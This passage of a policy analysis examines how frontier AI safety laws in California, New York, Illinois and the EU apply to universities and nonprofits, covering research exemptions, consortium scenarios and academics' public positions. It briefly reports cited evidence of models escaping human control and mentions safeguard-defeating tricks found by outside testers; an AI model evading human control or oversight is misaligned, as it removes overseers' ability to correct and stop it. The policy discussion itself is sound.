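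Developers below the revenue limit have light duties. Their basic transparency report has seven items, including the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A model card, the description that open developers usually publish with a model, is sufficient if it includes these items. If a smaller developer ignores the reporting duties, none of the three laws lets the attorney general seek the civil penalties in the table. Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, however, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. This protection might cover a doctoral student employed by a university to test its model for dangerous abilities.

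A large private university would have much more to do, especially in Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly independent audit is the most significant difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. Northwestern would have to hire an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety and, within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a redacted version and a summary of the findings.

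### Research access before release

The state laws help outside researchers in one way, by making supervised access slightly easier to arrange. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, but giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore let a university test an unreleased model without publishing a report first.

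Illinois adds "researching" the model to the list. In California and New York, a team that wants to study a model's internal workings might have to show that this counts as evaluation. The Illinois version still covers only research on the model itself, so a chemist who receives a model to help plan experiments is probably using it rather than researching it. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download cannot rely on the exception, because the developer does not know why most people want them.

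As of October 2026, Congress had not passed a compute-triggered law with a research exemption. President Biden's revoked executive order had asked "companies" for reports on model training, which left out most universities without explicitly exempting them. A future federal exemption would not automatically remove duties under state law. Congress would have to override the state laws, or the states would have to change them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception is unlikely to exempt many federally funded projects, since few research contracts would forbid a university to publish a model card or report an accident.

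### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Companies and nonprofits can use both exclusions. Public universities need them more than their American counterparts do, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

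Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research, but that anyone who puts a product of that research on the market must comply. Recital 109 says that people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models, though it encourages them to do so voluntarily. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create exemptions by themselves.

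The "sole purpose" condition is strict. A model that a university builds for its own experiments meets it, but it probably would not if the university also offered it to hospitals, schools or local companies, even if the model supports a lot of good science.

Publishing a model's weights may also count as placing the model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Free supply can count. A university could argue that it is publishing research, not carrying out a commercial activity. That argument is stronger for a single release alongside a scientific paper than for a series of models with technical support and industry users. The Commission raised its lower threshold so as not to cover research models, which also helps the university, though a court might not follow the Commission's view.

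For models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, which include all the large academic and nonprofit models described earlier, a university's choice of licence affects which relief it can claim under the Act. A research-only licence supports the claim that research is the model's sole purpose, as the Article 2(6) exclusion requires. But it disqualifies the model from the Act's open-source relief, which requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. If the university chooses an open licence, it can claim the open-source relief, but the exclusion becomes doubtful.

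That relief removes the duty to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It also frees developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Developers who qualify for the relief still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. None of the relief applies once a model counts as a systemic risk.

### A university consortium with a model of 2×10^26 operations

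Suppose Stanford, Berkeley and Columbia jointly train a general language model with 2×10^26 operations, without any company involved, and publish the weights under an open licence. If the chips run at half of peak speed, the training takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $224 million at two dollars per chip-hour. The answers in the table are inferences from the wording of the laws, and a court or regulator might disagree.

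| Rule | Does it apply? | Before release | At and after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes to Stanford and Columbia; Berkeley probably outside | Security, shutdown capability and safety protocol before training; risk assessment and safeguards before release | No release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit and compliance statement; incident reports |
| SB 53 | Yes to Stanford and Columbia; Berkeley unclear | Safety framework; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports |
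| RAISE Act | Yes to Stanford; Columbia exempt for research; Berkeley probably outside | For Stanford, registration, safety framework and incident reports | For Stanford, transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Yes to all three, if publishing the weights places the model on the market | Notice to the Commission, with unsettled timing | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary, model evaluation, risk mitigation, security and incident reports |

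SB 1047 would have been the most demanding. The consortium would have reached its cost threshold unless chips rented for less than about 90 cents an hour. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its safety tests, which many academics would do anyway.

Under the state laws now in force or about to take effect, the consortium's legal form could matter more than the model. If the three universities train it together under a contract, each private university has arguably trained a frontier model, and its own revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Suppose instead that they create a separate nonprofit that no single university controls, and it receives $250 million in grants and trains the model. Its revenue is below $500 million, so it has only the basic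 duties and avoids the Illinois audit and the civil penalties.

The separate organisation could not use Columbia's exemption in New York, because it is not a college. New York and Illinois also count a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. A regulator could use that phrase to treat the universities as one developer and add up their revenues, but the regulator would have to show that the nonprofit was not really independent.

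The size of the run creates the European timing problem. The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The consortium knows before it starts that its model will cross that threshold, after only 5% of training. But Article 2(8) excludes research before release, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A team that already plans a public release would be wise to notify the Commission early, though one that has not decided has a reasonable argument for waiting.

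If the consortium used the model only for research and never released it, it would probably have no duties in Europe. Stanford would still have duties in California, because SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and assess risks from internal use even if it never shares the model.

### If a company pays for the model or takes it over

A company that gave the consortium the $224 million would not become a frontier developer under the state laws just by providing the money, since it would not have trained anything. If it also ordered the run, chose the design and set the schedule, a court could find that it had "initiated the training". The company's revenue would count towards the consortium's only if the company controlled the consortium or the two had a common owner.

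In New York, an unconditional donation should not affect Columbia's exemption. An agreement that gives the company the finished model before anyone else would weaken the exemption, because Columbia would look more like a contractor than a university doing academic research. Europe deals with commissioned models more directly, treating a company that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name as the provider, even if professors did all the work.

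The outcome changes again if a spin-out company takes over the model after training. Suppose Columbia alone trains a model for research, then transfers all rights to a startup founded by two of its professors. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, the startup would have become the developer. Under the amended version, Columbia is exempt and the startup has not trained a frontier model, so perhaps nobody has to publish a transparency report or tell the state about an accident. New York could argue that building a model for a startup was never academic research. That argument would be convincing if Columbia had planned the transfer from the beginning, but much less so if the professors thought of the company a year later.

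California has a smaller version of the same gap. Stanford would have to publish a transparency report when it handed the model over, because giving a third party a model to use counts as deployment. But the spin-out would have no duties when it released the model to the public, because it trained nothing. Fine-tuning the model would probably not change this unless the spin-out itself used more than 10^26 operations.

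European law leaves less room for this. Research that leads to a product loses its exclusion when the product reaches the market. Either the university or the company must then comply, though lawyers might argue about which.

### If a nonprofit trains the model

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face pointed out in 2024 that charities and coalitions of researchers also train models. New York's exemption does not cover them. Ai2 or EleutherAI would be a frontier developer in all three states if it trained the 2×10^26-operation model, even if its work was identical to Columbia's.

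Ai2 would probably have lighter duties than Stanford. Its $152 million award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia would be less than a third of the revenue limit even if Ai2 counted it all in one year. EleutherAI is much smaller. Both would have to publish a model card with the required items and report any critical safety incident, but neither would face the civil penalties for large developers. These duties would add little to what open developers normally publish.

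In Europe, the exclusions depend on what the nonprofit does with its model, so Ai2 and a university would be in the same position.

### The case for an exemption

A legislator who wants to protect research can exempt certain institutions, work with a research purpose, or all work before release.

An exemption based on institution is easy to apply, because a state can look up whether a college is accredited and a professor knows from the start whether the law covers the project. Some risks are also lower at universities than at companies, because universities have no product launch to rush and academics gain reputation by publishing a model's flaws, which a company may have reason to hide. Exempting universities would also protect academic freedom, because a researcher could study a dangerous ability without first explaining the project to a state office.

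A purpose test fits the reason for the exemption better. If society benefits from research that nobody can sell, it benefits just as much when Ai2 does the work as when a university does. But almost every AI company does research and could claim to pass the test. The EU prevents this by requiring that research be the *sole* purpose, which also excludes universities whose models turn out to be useful for something else.

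An exemption for work before release is easier to apply than one based on purpose, which a regulator has to infer, because release is a public event. Researchers could train a model, deliberately damage it, remove its safeguards and compare the results without first writing a safety framework. Their duties would begin only when other people could use the model. This suits doctoral research, where the plan often changes every few months.

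The cost of compliance is a weak argument for exempting research at 10^26 operations, since a consortium that spends $224 million on chips can afford to publish a framework. The argument is stronger at the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, which a single university team can reach.

### The case against an exemption

The main objection to exempting research is that a released model carries the same risks whoever trained it, and nobody can recall published weights. New York's exemption could therefore free a university from reporting on the kind of model whose misuse is hardest to stop.

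Rules that apply only after release would miss some incidents. The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident includes stolen weights and a loss of control that lead to injury, and both can happen before release. Weights are harder to guard at universities, which have many visitors, shared computers and short-term staff. The case for exempting research from incident reporting is especially weak because reporting requires no work unless something goes wrong.

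An exemption could also encourage companies to move work into universities. A company might pay for a laboratory, let its professors train a model and then license the result. Regulators would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary collaboration, because partnerships between universities and companies are already common.

A company's incentive to misuse a research exemption by partnering with a university depends on how strict the law is. Under the RAISE Act, the company would avoid a safety framework, some reports and a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but it would have to share control of a model that cost over $100 million with a university whose staff want to publish. Few companies would accept that trade. The savings would be larger under a law like SB 1047, with yearly audits and fines tied to the cost of training. Honest researchers would also need an exemption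 more under a stricter law.

Legislators could reduce the problem without dropping the exemption. They could exempt universities and nonprofits from registration fees and audits while they study a model, but still require incident reports throughout and a transparency report at public release. They could also treat any company that acquires commercial rights to an exempt model as its developer, even if the university keeps the right to use it for research. This would be less simple than New York's exemption, because someone would have to track who held the rights.

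In California, the revenue test is a more urgent problem for universities than the lack of an exemption. Each year, the Department of Technology must consider, with input from academics and the open-source community, whether the term "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced frontier developers". If the Legislature counted only revenue from AI products and services, Stanford would have the same basic duties as Ai2. Both would still have to publish a report when they released a model.

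## What did academics and universities do about the laws that followed SB 1047?

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li co-led the expert group whose advice shaped California's next AI law, and several academics endorsed that law. In New York, several universities belonged to an organisation that advertised against the RAISE Act, but they may not have approved of the advertisements.

The New York bill exempted academic research, so its critics could hardly argue that it would regulate university research. They argued instead that companies would stop working with academics, and they repeated the older warning that companies would withhold open models. The objection that training compute is a poor trigger for legal duties has lasted best, and Li's group stated it more carefully.

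### What Li's working group said about thresholds

In September 2024 Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice on governing generative AI. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Chayes heads Berkeley's college of computing. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the final advice that June without arguing for or against any bill.

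The group heard from people on both sides of the SB 1047 dispute, not only Li's. Of the three Berkeley professors who headed the veto letter, Joseph Gonzalez was a senior advisor and Ion Stoica reviewed the draft. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had signed letters supporting the bill, also reviewed it. Reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result.

Its main conclusion on thresholds is that laws should not use training compute alone. Some of the reasons are familiar, such as better algorithms and the growing use of compute when a model answers. Bommasani and colleagues add that training compute does not reflect how a developer releases a model or how many people depend on it. They write that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to pick out developers for closer scrutiny.

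They find two other kinds of threshold promising for safety rules. One is based on tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and the other on a model's effect on the public, measured for example by its number of users. They admit that neither is ready, because it is unclear which tests are trustworthy enough and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

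These alternatives would not necessarily burden universities less. A compute threshold exempts a model trained with little compute, however dangerous it is, while a threshold based on tests could cover a small academic model that scored high on, say, designing viruses. Li warned in 2024 that academia would fall under SB 1047 if public investment grew, but a test-based rule could cover academic models without any new investment.

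If legal duties depended on test results, a research group might also plan and pay for a project without knowing whether it would have those duties. It can estimate its compute before training, but it learns its test results only afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues list being able to estimate compute in advance among the advantages of using it as a trigger.

They also caution against ordinary measures of a developer's size, such as head count. These can miss a small AI company and catch a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53's revenue test can likewise catch a rich university. But they say elsewhere that a revenue threshold may be appropriate in a law meant to shield startups, which is close to how California's legislators explained theirs.

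The table compares Li's commentary with the group's report and with SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report. The report is joint work, so it is not a record of Li's personal views.

| Subject | Li's commentary, August 2024 | Working group's report, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "Arbitrary" | Not to be used alone; at most a first filter | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test for most duties |
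| Misuse by other people | Wrong to hold the original developer liable | No proposal for dividing duties between developer and modifier | No new liability for harm |
| Open models | A "kill switch" would devastate open-source work | Useful to science but easier to misuse; rules for them out of scope | No shutdown duty and no ban on risky releases |
| Researchers' access | Universities would lose models and data | Legal protection for independent testers | Public safety information |
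| Public computing | More investment needed | Out of scope | CalCompute, without money |
| Harms of most concern | Bias and deepfakes | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control | Catastrophic risks |

The report misdescribes SB 1047 by mentioning only the $100 million cost threshold and omitting that a model also had to exceed 10^26 operations. Li's commentary had also misdescribed this provision, by treating the two tests as alternatives.

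The biggest change from Li's commentary is the treatment of catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence of AI helping novices with weapons, and of models escaping human control, had grown between their March draft and June. They still call the evidence inconclusive, but they reject the idea that legislators must wait for observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. This is a direct answer to the many opponents of SB 1047 who had dismissed its benefits as hypothetical.

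### Open models and independent testing

The group said little about the subjects Li had stressed most in 2024. It noted that several kinds of research, including safety research, need open weights, and that open models may also be easier for malicious people to misuse. But it treated rules for open models and public funding for research computing as outside its scope. The report therefore neither repeats nor withdraws Li's prediction that regulation would cause universities to lose their models.

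It also leaves open how to treat modified copies of a model, which was the best-supported part of Li's complaint about liability. A footnote says that legislators may want to give a model's first developer different duties from those of someone who later modifies it, but it does not say how to divide those duties.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of outside researchers are willing to test companies' models, far more than any company employs, and that people with varied backgrounds notice different problems. Outsiders are also less likely to have a commercial reason to play down what they find.

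The main obstacle is that companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. The working group supported the idea and compared it to existing protections for people who look for flaws in ordinary software.

It also called for a reliable way to report findings to more than one developer, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

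Li's 2024 commentary described universities mainly as victims of regulation, while the 2025 report counts academics among the people who would make it work, because a company's published safety claims are more useful if outsiders can check them. Companies were publishing little that outsiders could check at the time. On the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, the average was 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on society.

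### Academic reactions to SB 53

SB 53 followed part of this advice. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill requires companies to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations and report critical incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. The whistleblower provisions protect employees, but the release lists no equivalent for outside researchers, whose protection was the group's most useful proposal for academics.

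SB 53 addressed several complaints from 2024. According to Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. It also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. These provisions were the most likely to make a company keep its weights private, so the argument that academics will lose open models is much weaker without them. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and still did not exempt research, so those two complaints remained.

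The release quotes three academics who supported the bill. Clark Barrett, a research professor of computer science at Stanford and co-director of its Center for AI Safety, called it "a positive step" towards balancing progress and prudence. Stuart Russell repeated the complaint from the 2024 letter that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at Berkeley and spoke in a personal capacity, expected the bill to produce public information that would reveal threats in time.

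Newman's reason is the most relevant to research. Wiener's office points out that under the EU AI Act companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to post less detailed plans publicly. Academics can study a published plan even if the company has redacted parts of it.

Wiener's office chose these quotations to persuade Newsom to sign, so they don't measure academic opinion. The release names Li as a leader of the working group but contains no endorsement from her. Barrett's support is still notable because he works at Li's university and directs a research centre that regulation might affect.

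### The AI Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

Two days before New York's RAISE Act passed, the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the legislature's leaders on behalf of the open-source community, which it said included "academic experts". It predicted that the bill would force leading laboratories to limit their research in the state. In a post about the letter, the Alliance also criticised FLOP as an outdated trigger for regulation.

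The AI Alliance later published a campaign page acknowledging that colleges and universities "are exempt when engaging in academic research". But the Alliance argued that most advances behind New York's AI industry had come from company laboratories, often working with academics. Because those laboratories had no exemption, it said, they might move their research out of the state or end collaborations with New York academics.

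This argument has a serious gap. According to the page, the bill applied to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in New York. A company that moved its laboratory to New Jersey would still have had to comply if New Yorkers used its model. Ending a partnership with Columbia would not have removed the company's duties either, because they came from training a very expensive model.

The argument is stronger for a model that a company builds for its own use and never offers in New York, because developing it partly at a New York university could have brought it under the bill when it would not otherwise have been covered. But this problem would arise only in collaborations on frontier models, and few academic projects come near that size.

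The page's main text also says that the bill covered developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or on a model distilled from one (a smaller model trained on the larger model's output). But its footnote gives a threshold of $100 million for ordinary frontier models and $5 million only for distilled ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* says the bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. By that description, a startup whose only large project was a $5 million distillation would have had no duties under the bill.

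The Alliance also argued that the exemption ignored the safety concerns that academic models might raise. That is a reasonable objection to any research exemption, but addressing it would mean regulating universities more, which conflicts with a campaign to protect research.

### What the universities' membership shows

The Alliance's advertisements began on 23 November 2025, while Governor Kathy Hochul was considering the bill. Field (2025) put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 in the Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Citing Meta's Ad Library, a public record of Facebook and Instagram ads, Field reported that the campaign may have reached more than two million people. The ad text Field quotes is about jobs and investment and does not mention academic research.

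The reach figure is uncertain. According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, paid between $57,000 and almost $70,000 for Facebook advertisements that appeared about two million times. If the figure is right, the Alliance reached people at less than half that price, which is possible because prices vary with the audience. The Alliance spent little compared with the Network, which had put more than $100,000 into digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

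Field named nine academic members of the Alliance: New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Penn and Yale. The Verge asked them whether they knew they had "inadvertently" been part of the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time the article appeared.

Field's headline that "universities were part of the push against" the bill is true only in that they belonged to the organisation behind the push. Neither membership nor a failure to answer a journalist shows that a university endorsed, paid for or knew about the advertisements. The Alliance also catalogues trustworthy datasets and ranks priorities for AI safety, so a university may have joined for the research.

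The June letter is even weaker evidence of universities' views. It came from the AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Field describes the Alliance as a nonprofit in partnership with a trade association. A university that joined the nonprofit may not belong to the association that signed the letter.

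Field also lists links between some universities and AI companies, such as an agreement that gives 50,000 people at Northeastern access to Anthropic's Claude. These links do little to explain the advertisements, because Field does not name Anthropic or OpenAI as a member of the Alliance.

It is still fair to ask the universities to explain themselves. An organisation that claims to speak for academics gains credibility from its member universities, and a university that disagreed with the campaign could easily have said so.

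### A professor's case against the bill

Cameron Miller, an associate professor of management at Syracuse University, opposed the bill under his own name in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. He acknowledged the bill's exemption for academics but thought its wording was too ambiguous to protect partnerships between universities and companies, especially those that lead to commercial products. He saw this as a threat to Empire AI, New York's research computing consortium.

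Miller cited a collaboration in which Google DeepMind and Yale identified a possible route to new cancer therapies. He warned that the bill could expose such work to "enormous new liabilities" and delay models "as they await government approval". He was wrong about the delay, since the bill relied on a developer's own tests and did not require state approval. His warning about liabilities would apply only if the partners trained a frontier model. Google would have had duties for its largest models whether or not it worked with a university.

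He was right that the exemption was unclear, since a joint project with a commercial aim might not count as academic research. The amended law exempts Empire AI by name, which addresses that part of his complaint, but it does little to clarify whether other partnerships are exempt.

Miller also expected leading developers to reduce or suspend access to open models because they could not control what other people did with them. This indirect argument had changed little since 2024. It had some force against the bill as passed, because the ban on risky releases would have applied to open models too.

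Other academics supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton was among its prominent backers, according to Transformer. A document explaining the bill on the New York State Senate website links to the California working group's report, so lawmakers were supporting a stricter bill than SB 53 with work that Li had co-led.

### How the rewrite affected research

On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul wanted to replace the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

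The deal removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the fines. Field also reports that Hochul gave companies longer to disclose safety incidents, but the final agreement does not seem to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) gives a limit of 72 hours, the same limit that the Alliance's page gives for the original bill.

The amended law was good for academics who depend on open models, because a company could now release a model's weights without having to satisfy a state standard of acceptable risk. It was less helpful to universities that might train a very large model themselves, because it has no cost test and its exemption covers only institutions in New York.

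Suppose Stanford trained a 10^26-operation model for $60 million and someone ran it in New York. The bill that the legislature passed would have excluded Stanford on cost alone, and it also exempted Stanford's academic research. The amended law would treat Stanford as a large frontier developer, with no exemption. Its duties are lighter, but more of them could apply to a university outside the state. The changes that industry groups wanted therefore differed from those that would have helped academic developers.

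### Academic positions in 2026

Li returned to the subject in a Bloomberg Television interview on 22 September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, she said companies should not be the only judges of their own systems' safety. She wanted independent bodies and public institutions, including universities, to set benchmarks, and said industry and government should share the responsibility.

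This is close to the 2025 report and consistent with her 2024 commentary, which opposed one bill but called legislation "critical". The reported remarks do not mention compute thresholds or any particular law, so it is unclear whether she still thinks such rules endanger academic research. Her proposal would give universities more influence over the companies but also more work, and someone would have to pay for the benchmarks and the people who run them.

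Other academics were more worried about the economy. In July 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab organised a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including Bengio and 16 Nobel laureates. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, reports that the signatories asked governments and industry to build guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Someone can support guardrails in general and still oppose a compute threshold, so the statement is only weak evidence about the research objection.

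By the autumn, scholars were also discussing how governments should respond to dangerous systems. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* asked its experts which regulatory actions were necessary. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covered a forum on what the cyberattack on Hugging Face meant for government policy. These statements and events came from individual scholars and research centres, and do not show universities' institutional positions.

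A federal law could revive the older form of the objection. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode in favour of strong AI legislation, Wiblin saw signs that the Congress elected in November 2026 might have supermajorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches", though a presidential veto would still be hard to overcome. The first two would hardly affect the supply of open models, but a shutdown duty could end the release of the largest ones unless Congress limited it to copies the developer controls, as California's legislators did in August 2024.
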